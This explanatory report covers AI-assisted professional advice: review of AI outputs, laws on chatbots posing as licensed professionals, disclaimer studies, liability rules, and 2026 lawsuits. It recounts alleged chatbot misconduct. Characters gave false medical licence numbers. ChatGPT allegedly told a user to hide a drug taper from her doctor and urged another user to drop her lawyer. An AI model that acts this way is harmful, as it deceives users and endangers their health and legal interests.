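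*From Process to Evidence* (2026) adds that reviewers lack the information they need to review well. A lawyer's certification of a brief shows that a review took place, but not that the review caught the mistakes. The lawyer has to decide whether to spend an hour checking the quotations or the argument without knowing which the tool tends to get wrong. Developers could measure and publish failure rates for each kind of task, and repeat the tests when the model changes.

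Organisations could measure their reviewers too, by planting errors in old, closed files. If a reviewer finds 20 of 40 planted errors, c, the share of errors caught, probably lies between 35% and 65%. The share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, o, is much harder to measure precisely. In the example with an 8% error rate, review stops helping once o passes 4.3%, and an organisation would need more than 4,000 correct outputs to reliably distinguish 4.3% from 5%. Few hospitals or law firms could do this alone, so many of them will not know whether their review helps.

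The other conclusion is that people should stop reviewing individual outputs for some tasks. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argue for this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026. They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease, and that physicians who correct the AI are likely to make its results worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some areas by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

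The argument is consistent with the inequality and with most of the trials, none of which clearly found that a physician with AI outperformed the AI alone. It is weaker on patient outcomes. Nearly all the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, as epocrates points out. Two of the essay's four authors also have commercial interests in autonomous care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that medicine has often improved a measurable step without improving patients' health, and cites the Kenyan trial as the latest case. The Norwegian results also cast some doubt on the essay's prediction that physicians' skills will decline through AI use.

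John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many patients would agree, and a doctor can examine and comfort them as well as check a diagnosis. But patients' wish to see a doctor doesn't show that the doctor will catch the AI's mistakes.

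The two conclusions are compatible if reviewers concentrate on the cases where they are most likely to help. Suppose the AI with an 8% error rate can flag its 10 most doubtful cases in every 100, and these contain 60% of its errors. The reviewer from the first example sees only those 10. They contain 4.8 errors, of which the reviewer corrects 2.4, and 5.2 correct outputs, of which the reviewer wrongly changes about 0.3. The total falls from 8 errors to 5.9, compared with 8.6 if the same person reviewed everything, and the reviewer has ten times as long for each case. However, the other 3.2 errors per 100 are in cases the AI did not flag, and would reach the patient or client unreviewed.

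## When do people take an AI's answer for a professional's judgment?

People take an AI's answer for a professional's judgment when they believe a licensed human wrote it or a professional checked it, or when they know an AI wrote it but rely on it as if someone were responsible for it. US states have mostly legislated against chatbots that pose as licensed humans. Relying on an answer that nobody is responsible for is probably much more common and is harder to prohibit.

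Suppose three people with severe headaches each receive the message "This is probably a migraine, so rest in a dark room." The first gets it in a chat with "Dr. Patel", a piece of software they mistake for a doctor. The second gets it through a clinic's website, under the clinic's logo, and assumes a nurse has read it. The third gets it from a well-known chatbot and assumes a large company wouldn't let it answer if the answers were unsafe. A label saying that an AI wrote the message would correct the first person's mistake and might prompt the second to ask whether a nurse had read it. It wouldn't help the third, who already knows the message came from an AI.

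### Chatbots that claim a medical licence

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, whose site Character.AI lets people create characters and chat with them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, listed as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have practised for seven years and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number.

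Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act bars anyone without a licence from practising medicine or attempting to offer to practise it. The board can ask a court to stop the conduct without showing that it injured anyone. This helps the state, because its main witness is an investigator who knew he was talking to software. The complaint cites about 45,500 interactions with the character Emilie but gives no estimate of how many people took part or how many believed Emilie was a doctor.

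According to the law firm Dechert, Character Technologies contends that no user can reasonably claim to have relied on a character's advice, because its characters are fictional and every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. The company has a point, since people visit the site for role-play and nobody would prosecute an actor for playing a doctor on television. But unlike a television doctor, a chatbot character responds to the user's own symptoms. The disclaimer is weakest when a user asks about a licence. A licence number adds little to a story, so a user who asks for one may be trying to find out whether the doctor is real.

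The argument about reliance would matter more if an injured user were claiming damages. Pennsylvania is seeking a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues, according to the Shapiro Administration's announcement of the suit. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that Kentucky's attorney general has separately sued the same company, alleging that it preys on children.

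Other sites besides Character.AI have this problem. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test of popular companion and role-playing chatbots by the news organisation Spotlight PA. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor character, or wrote a description to create one, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

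The five cases differ in how much the user contributed. Replika's chatbot at first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a false number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, and a user who gives that instruction is hardly deceived. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" already existed and had more than 37,000 "connectors", so a user could meet the character without inventing any of it. The test shows that these products easily generate false credentials, but it did not measure how often people believe them.

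### Laws against posing as a professional

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends existing bans on false professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits any term, letter or phrase in an AI product or its advertising that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

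According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the bill's author said consumers should be able to trust, for example, that a "nurse advice" chat box has a human nurse behind it. Licensing boards enforce the law and can ask a court for an injunction. In its *Legislative Analysis* (2025), the Medical Board of California planned new codes to track complaints and expected that the number of complaints might rise.

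AB 489 covers only health professions, so it does not stop a chatbot from posing as a lawyer or an investment adviser. It also deals more with who provides advice than with who has checked it. If a company falsely labelled an AI's answers "reviewed by a doctor", a licensing board might struggle to argue that the label implied a doctor had provided the answers. California's general law against false advertising would fit that case better.

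An older California rule deals with patients who wrongly believe that a professional has checked a message. Clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must disclose this and explain how to reach a human. The rule exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, which makes sense because the provider then takes responsibility for the text. But a patient who sees no notice can't tell whether a nurse wrote the message or quickly approved an AI draft, and the clinic does not have to name the reviewer.

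New York's bill would cover lawyers as well as health professionals. Its first version was much broader. As Dechert explains, it would have barred a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws reserve for professionals. It would also have let users sue. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the sponsors aim to ensure that professional advice comes only from licensed humans.

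Senators narrowed the bill in May 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025) would prohibit the company operating a chatbot from knowingly letting it impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. The attorney general would enforce the bill, and users could no longer sue under it. The company would have to display a clear notice that the chatbot is an AI, but could not use that notice to escape liability. It would not be liable if a user had deliberately got round its safeguards.

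The narrower version is better. The original would have stopped a chatbot from explaining a tenant's rights even if it was accurate and clearly labelled as software, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. The treatment of notices is also sensible, because a company should not be able to offer a fictitious doctor and then rely on small print. But the bill would exempt developers that only license their technology to the operator, so a small role-playing site could be liable for a tendency of the model it licenses.

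| | Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | California's AB 489 | New York's S7263-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence | Wording that implies a licensed human is providing an AI's health advice | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional |
| Who enforces it | The medical board or a state commissioner, through the courts | The licensing board for the profession concerned | The attorney general |
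| Consequences | A court order to stop | A court order to stop, with each use a separate violation | A court order to stop and up to $15,000 a day |
| Status | In force | In force since January 2026 | Not passed |

Dechert reported that the New York bill passed the Senate on 26 May 2026. The official record, as reproduced in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), shows only an amendment that day, followed by a return to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June. If the bill does not pass before the 2025–2026 session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

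Some states have gone further for mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Such a ban can cover a chatbot that never claims to be human, so it also affects people who know they are confiding in software and rely on it anyway. They lose whatever help the software was giving them.

### Do people prefer advice from an AI?

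People may find an AI's advice more convincing than a professional's even when they aren't told who wrote it. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) found in two experiments that people who did not know whether legal advice came from a lawyer or a language model were more willing to act on the model's. In a third experiment, people asked to identify the source of the advice did better than chance.

The model's advice used more complex language than the lawyers'. It averaged 72, against their 57, on a readability scale where longer sentences and more long words raise the score. This may have made the advice sound more expert, but the experiments did not test that separately. Lawyers also have to consider their reputation, their licence and the risk of a negligence claim, which could make their advice more guarded and so less appealing to act on.

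A blind comparison therefore leaves out much of what a client pays a lawyer for. Someone who chooses the more persuasive of two texts may be choosing the one whose author would face no consequences for bad advice. The experiments measured what people said they would do, so they don't show how many would follow either text in a real dispute.

*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a Chicago lawsuit that the insurer Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in March 2026. Nippon alleges that Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim, uploaded letters from her lawyer to ChatGPT. It allegedly confirmed her doubts, encouraged her to dismiss the lawyer, and drafted dozens of filings after a judge had refused to reopen the case. OpenAI replied that the complaint has no merit. If the allegations are right, Dela Torre knew she was using software but gave its opinion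 more weight than her lawyer's.

### The Oxford trial of medical self-assessment

Besides following bad advice, people who rely on a chatbot can fail to benefit from a model that could have given them the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, found that this happened often.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person should consider. The researchers assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Most participants did two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

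| Who or what answered | At least one relevant condition identified |
|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The models in conversation with participants | About 69% |
| Participants using a model, in their final answers | Under 34.5% |
| Participants using their normal methods | About 47% |

heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that people who used a model were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition than people who did not, and no better at choosing what to do. Overall, 43% of participants chose the right course of action, and participants tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and were much better at naming a disease than at deciding how quickly someone needed help.

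The table shows two separate failures. Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, largely because the model did not get the facts it needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant supplied more in only 7 of them. Accuracy fell by about another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, even though the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

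Participants were only partly to blame for the second loss. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

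A doctor would have asked how suddenly the headache began and made sure the patient understood the answer. Someone who hears that an AI passes medical exams may assume it also does this. Bean and colleagues found that an AI's results on exam-style questions and in conversations with simulated patients did not predict how well real people would do when using it.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and a person in real pain would know the symptoms better and take more care. The models are also old. Newer ones reason better and may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. Choukhmane and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 give this some support, but their simulated investors followed the advice exactly, so the study did not test the stage at which the Oxford participants lost the most, and a better model may not fix that stage.

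### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its products for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 treats health, law, insurance and finance as high-risk uses. A business that uses Claude to advise consumers in these fields must disclose that it uses AI and have a qualified professional review the output before consumers see it.

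These rules work reasonably well for a company that builds a product on someone else's model, because it can hire a doctor or lawyer to do the review. They help much less when someone at home asks a chatbot about chest pain, because that person has no professional to involve and the chatbot generally answers anyway. OpenAI said after its 2025 revision that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed.

OpenAI also encourages people to ask ChatGPT about their health. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), one of several injury suits against the company, quotes OpenAI's description of the product as one "to support, not replace, medical care". Futurism's *Not a Doctor* quotes a similar statement that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care". These disclaimers don't contradict the promotion, but "support" implies that the user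 has a doctor, and many people probably turn to a chatbot because they don't.

The two companies' products did well on impersonation in the Spotlight PA test, but they seem to give tailored advice more freely than the companies' policies allow. GPT-5.2 recommended Vanguard products, with no adviser involved, in some of its answers to the requests that Choukhmane and colleagues collected. OpenAI might reply that such advice does not require a licence. Nippon argues that OpenAI's change of policy on legal advice came too late and proves that the company could foresee the risk. If courts accept that argument, companies may become reluctant to write such policies.

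### Do disclaimers work?

Disclaimers in medical answers had almost disappeared by early 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five developers 500 medical questions, based on real internet searches, three times each. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

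| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain, but the later decline is clear. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest on questions about medicines and drug interactions, at 2.5%, although a wrong answer there can be dangerous.

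Sharma and colleagues also report that the disclaimer rate for questions about medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 26.9% of mammograms and 68.8% of chest X-rays, which would put a simple average of the four 2025 models at about 10%. Disclaimers on images still became rarer, but the drop was probably smaller than reported.

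People probably received more warning than the study found. It did not count advice to see a doctor, which is often more useful than a statement about the model's qualifications. It also accessed the models through the interface that programmers use, so it would have missed any permanent notice on a chatbot's website.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but they measured only whether disclaimers were present, not whether the disclaimers changed what anyone did. A universal disclaimer probably wouldn't do much. Suppose 5 answers in 100 are seriously wrong. If all 100 carry the same disclaimer, the chance of a serious error in any answer is still 5%, and the reader can't tell which answers to check. If the system could instead attach a warning to just 10 answers, including 3 of the 5 errors, the chance of a serious error would be 30% with a warning and about 2%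 without one, which would give the reader a reason to treat the two groups differently.

The second approach is also risky, because people may take the absence of a warning as approval, and 2 of the 5 errors would carry no warning. Sharma and colleagues partly recognise the value of varying disclaimers, since they also recommend adapting them to the seriousness of the question. Doing both well is hard, because readers who see a notice on every answer about sore throats may have stopped reading notices by the time they ask about chest pain.

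Warnings can also disappear during a long conversation. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes an allegation that ChatGPT first told a man to see a physician but dropped this advice in later conversations, and that he later had a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs. No court has tested this claim. But a study that asks each question in a new conversation, as Sharma and colleagues' did, could not detect such a failure.

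A general disclaimer is most useful to someone who would otherwise think a human is replying. It is much less useful to the Oxford participants, who knew they were using an AI but needed to know which facts to supply and how quickly to act.

### More useful things to tell the user

A company could replace general notices with statements about the particular answer. For the person with a severe headache, they might look like this:

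| General notice | More useful statement |
|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes" | "No health professional has read this answer" |
| "This is not medical advice" | "You have not said how quickly the pain began or whether your neck is stiff" |
| "Consult a professional" | "Call an ambulance now if the pain became severe within minutes" |

A company can correct the belief that a professional must have seen an answer by stating who has checked it. If someone has, the company should name the person and describe what they checked, because "reviewed by doctors" could mean that a doctor read this answer or that a panel approved some sample answers a year ago. With a name, the user can also question the reviewer and look up their licence. A name and licence number can be false, as Emilie's number was, so the company should link to the licensing board's public register.

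Listing the missing facts deals with the incomplete descriptions that caused many of the failures in the Oxford trial. Asking for those facts before answering would often be better still. In other fields, a chatbot that suggests how to split someone's savings could point out that the user has not mentioned any debts, and one that explains an eviction notice could ask for its date, because the time to respond may be short.

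Advice to see a professional is more useful when it includes a reason and a deadline. "Consult a doctor" leaves the user to decide whether that means tonight or next month, and the Oxford participants tended to underestimate urgency. The models they used were not very good at judging it either, so a developer would have to test this advice carefully. If the system sends everyone with a headache to hospital, it will waste people's time and they will learn to ignore it.

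Developers could compare the two columns of the table by repeating the Oxford trial with a current model, showing general notices to one group and specific statements to another. They would need about 800 responses in each group, compared with 600 in the original trial, to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 50% in the share who choose the right course of action.

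## Who pays when AI-assisted advice causes harm?

When AI-assisted advice injures someone, the professional who relied on it, or that professional's employer or insurer, usually pays. The developer may also be liable if its software was defective, but courts have decided few such claims. If the injured person took the advice directly from a chatbot, the developer is often the only party to sue, and the main lawsuits of this kind are unresolved.

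### One missed diagnosis

Suppose a scan of a patient's broken rib also shows a small shadow on the lung. The radiologist's report recommends another scan in three months, but the patient moves to a new city before then. A year later the patient sees a new doctor about a cough. The AI summary of the record mentions the rib but omits the shadow. The doctor, who has 15 minutes, reads only the summary and diagnoses a chest infection. Nine months later, another doctor finds lung cancer that has spread.

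| Route | Whom the patient sues | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | The doctor | The doctor fell below the standard of care, and this caused the injury |
| Vicarious liability | The clinic, as employer | An employee's negligence at work caused the injury |
| Direct negligence | The clinic | It chose, tested or staffed the system carelessly, and this caused the injury |
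| Product liability | The developer | The software was a defective product, and the defect caused the injury |

The claim against the doctor depends on whether a reasonable doctor would have opened the scan report. The patient's case is stronger if the doctor knew the tool sometimes left out findings, or if the summary listed a chest scan with a link to the report. It is weaker if the clinic had tested the tool and found it reliable. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* warns that professionals who "rubber stamp" an AI's assessment risk a negligence claim.

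The patient must also prove that the delay caused the harm. If prompt treatment offered an 80% chance of a cure and the delay cut this to 30%, the patient can probably show that earlier treatment would have worked. If the chance fell from 45% to 20%, the patient probably can't, because a cure was never more likely than not. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delay had reduced a man's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%, and Britain's highest court refused to compensate him for the lost chance. Many US states would instead award a share of the damages. A patient with losses of $1 million whose chance fell by 25 percentage points would receive $250,000.

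A clinic is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself, but a claim on this basis fails if the doctor's reliance on the summary was reasonable. The patient would then need to show that the clinic itself was careless, for example because it never compared summaries with full records or scheduled visits so tightly that nobody had time to open a scan report. This second claim fits the example well, but the evidence for it is in the clinic's own files.

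A product liability claim often spares the patient from proving that the developer was careless. But US courts have sometimes treated software as a service or as information, which product liability does not cover. The patient must also identify a defect, and in many states that means describing a reasonable alternative design. That is easy here, since the software could always list any follow-up a radiologist recommended. The developer might reply that it told doctors to check the full record. For drugs and medical devices, an adequate warning to the doctor can protect the manufacturer.

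Light regulation can leave a developer more exposed in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. The developer of a summarising tool that falls outside FDA review gets no such protection.

Contracts then determine how the clinic and the developer share the loss. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the clinic and 20% to the doctor. Some states let the patient collect everything from the clinic, which can then seek the developer's $500,000 share from it. But if their contract caps the developer's liability to the clinic at one year's fees, or $60,000, the clinic and its doctor bear the other $940,000. The patient didn't sign the contract, so the cap doesn't apply to them and they could still pursue the developer directly.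 The developer might then recover the money from the clinic if the contract requires the clinic to cover such claims.

### The same error without a doctor

Suppose the patient instead uploads the same record to a public chatbot, which overlooks the shadow and suggests a chest infection. The patient then has no claim against the doctor or the clinic, but can still claim that the chatbot was defective or its developer negligent, and perhaps that the developer practised medicine without a licence. Licensing laws mostly give regulators a right to act, but a court may treat a breach as evidence of negligence.

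When no doctor stands between a chatbot and the patient, the developer loses one of its best defences but gains others. It can argue that the patient was partly at fault for not seeing a doctor, which would reduce the damages in most states. It can also rely on the terms of use the patient accepted. OpenAI's US terms have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the past year's fees, though courts often refuse to enforce such limits when someone is physically injured.

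### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

A doctor who uses AI can face a claim for following incorrect advice or for rejecting correct advice. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) concluded that doctors were generally safest legally if they kept to standard care, whatever the AI recommended. This gave doctors a reason to ignore AI when it recommended something unusual but better, which is where it could help most.

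Jurors may be more favourable to AI than that analysis implies. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not lead to similar leniency.

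In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 US adults a short account of a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For each diagnosis, the accounts differed only in the information about AI.

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient (brain bleed) | Sided with the patient (cancer) |
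|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. Participants were 15 to 23 percentage points more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI than when the AI had also missed the problem. When the AI also missed the problem, the radiologist fared little or no better than with no AI. The doctor in the lung example is in roughly this position. Disclosing the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case, but its smaller effects in the cancer case could be due to chance.

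Real jurors hear experts and discuss the case, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. The results could still influence doctors. If half of the alarms are false, a radiologist who orders another test after every alarm to avoid lawsuits would order one unnecessary test for each useful one.

The same research group reported in 2026 that the order of work also affects how people judge the radiologist. In another case about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, about 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. About 53% thought so when the radiologist read the scan alone first and then again with the AI. This difference could encourage professionals to work alone first even in tasks where that is less effective, since Everett and colleagues' physicians chose diagnoses and next steps less well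 when they went before the AI.

### Does better AI create a duty to use it?

Courts can require a precaution that most of an industry neglects. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug companies supplied radios. By the same reasoning, a patient could argue that a doctor should have used an AI system that would have found the shadow the doctor missed.

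In *From Optional to Obligatory* (Oxford Law Blogs), Berz explains why he rejects a duty based on average accuracy alone. A court weighs the size of the risk and the seriousness of the harm against the cost and usefulness of a precaution. A doctor may not know how often the AI errs with patients like theirs, because the developer may have tested it on different people. The doctor must also compare the AI's ability with their own. If a system is right in 92% of cases and the average doctor in 85%, a specialist who is right in 94% has no obvious reason to defer to it.

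A public body could make this comparison for everyone, as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence does when it recommends treatments. Berz sees such guidance as one way a duty could develop. Relying on this guidance is more realistic than expecting each doctor to assess a developer's test data.

The argument against a duty to use AI is strongest for systems that give a diagnosis the doctor can't easily check. It is much weaker for software that searches a record for overlooked follow-up recommendations, because a doctor can read the original report in a minute and decide what to do. Courts could reasonably require that kind of tool first, even if they never require doctors to accept an AI's diagnosis.

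### The 2026 lawsuits over ChatGPT's health advice

Several people sued OpenAI in California in 2026 over advice that no professional had seen. No court has yet decided whether their allegations are true.

In May, the parents of Sam Nelson sued over his death from an accidental overdose at 19. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. They say the combination of the two drugs and alcohol killed him.

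Scott Winters, a pastor from Florida, sued in July over a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs. According to the complaint from his lawyers at Tech Justice Law, GPT-4o diagnosed him with a disorder of the nervous system and told him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement. It allegedly said his dizzy spells would not count as serious until he had eight to ten more. Hours before the emergency in July 2025, he asked about tenderness in his groin and the chatbot allegedly called it "not something dangerous". He says his doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clot.

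ArentFox Schiff counts eight claims in the Winters case, including defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorised practice of medicine. Winters also asks the court to order GPT-4o destroyed and ChatGPT Health paused until independent auditors have examined it.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. It also said that blaming chatbots alone was misguided and could keep people from helpful tools, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). OpenAI may be able to use parts of Winters's account, since he says relatives urged him to seek care. He answers that the chatbot had isolated him from them and convinced him that treatment could be dangerous.

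In October, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died in February at 31, filed a similar suit. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes their allegations. Wan worried that her medicine, lamotrigine, affected her speech before job interviews. They allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to cut her dose from 400 milligrams a day to none over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. A medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

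Causation may be hard to prove in this case. The FDA's label for lamotrigine advises reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, so the alleged plan was not obviously too fast. People with epilepsy can also die suddenly while taking their medicine. The parents' stronger point may be the alleged advice to hide the change, because a doctor who knew about it could have warned her or prescribed another drug. The amount of lamotrigine in her blood after death was about a fifth of the laboratory's lower limit, which supports the claim that she had largely stopped taking it.

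OpenAI called Wan's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after she died. Retiring a model reasonably answers a request to change it, but does not affect a claim for harm the model has already caused. OpenAI's newer products may also be at issue. ArentFox Schiff cites a Mount Sinai evaluation in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

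The allegation of unlicensed practice may help these plaintiffs less than it seems to. Pennsylvania can rely on a licensing law against Character.AI without showing that anyone was hurt, but someone seeking damages must prove that the advice caused the injury, and bad advice can cause harm whether or not the adviser has a licence. The design claims deal more directly with what went wrong, such as the chatbot allegedly giving fewer warnings as Winters's conversations grew longer.

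Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, or argue that the user or someone else was at fault.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The lawsuit over Graciela Dela Torre's use of ChatGPT raises the same issue in law, except that the insurer is suing, not the person who took the advice. Nippon Life (2026) alleges that she gave up any right to sue over her disability claim when she settled it in January 2024. A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that she could not. ChatGPT allegedly told her that his reply was "gaslighting" and drafted a motion to reopen the case, which she filed. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, finding that she had simply had second thoughts.

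Dela Torre also added Nippon to a new lawsuit against other companies. Besides the motion to reopen, the complaint lists 87 documents across the two cases. The first case had 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. The second had 44 motions and similar documents and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One document appears on both lists but is counted once in the total. One of the 87 documents cited a ruling that did not exist.

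Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to breach it.
- **Abuse of process.** OpenAI helped her use the courts to harass Nippon.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** ChatGPT gave legal advice and drafted court papers in Illinois without a licence.

It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in the state.

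In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person and has no "legal knowledge or skill", according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It said Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool, and that the judge in her case could deal with any bad arguments. OpenAI also argued that software that predicts words cannot have the knowledge and intent that the first two claims require.

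Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, sets out Nippon's reply that if ChatGPT is a tool, OpenAI is responsible for it under product liability law. Nippon argues that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, shown in how the company trained the model, and alleges that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon later pointed out that OpenAI had described AI agents that broke into another company's systems as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The case was still pending in October 2026.

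OpenAI has the better argument on inducement. By Nippon's own account, Dela Torre had already told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case when ChatGPT commented on his reply. Automated monitoring of millions of chats also doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about one settlement. But the defence that ChatGPT is only a tool could hurt OpenAI in the health cases, because the maker of a defective tool can be liable even without intent.

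The licensing claim is harder to predict. Pierga (2026) argues in *GPT, Esquire* that a person who gave Dela Torre the same help would probably have been practising law, because the help was specific to her case and she relied on it. But Nippon's lawyers based the claim on a statute written for unlicensed individuals rather than on Illinois's 1917 law against corporations practising law, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. That choice makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that software is not covered.

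Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) argues that the case should be about product design, and that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to refuse to draw legal conclusions about a particular person's situation. Treating the case this way would let courts decide one question about the design instead of a separate dispute over every conversation. However, product liability mainly compensates for physical injury and damaged property, whereas Nippon spent money on lawyers. A strict refusal would also have stopped ChatGPT from giving Dela Torre the advice she needed, that her settlement was binding.

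Nippon may struggle to use OpenAI's October 2025 ban on tailored legal advice as evidence against OpenAI. US federal courts generally don't allow a later safety measure as proof of earlier fault, because that would discourage companies from making improvements. They may allow it for other purposes, such as showing that a change was possible when the company denies that it was.

### The EU's new product liability rules

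The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, while US courts are still working out whether it is one. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. The developer can't use a contract to exclude this liability.

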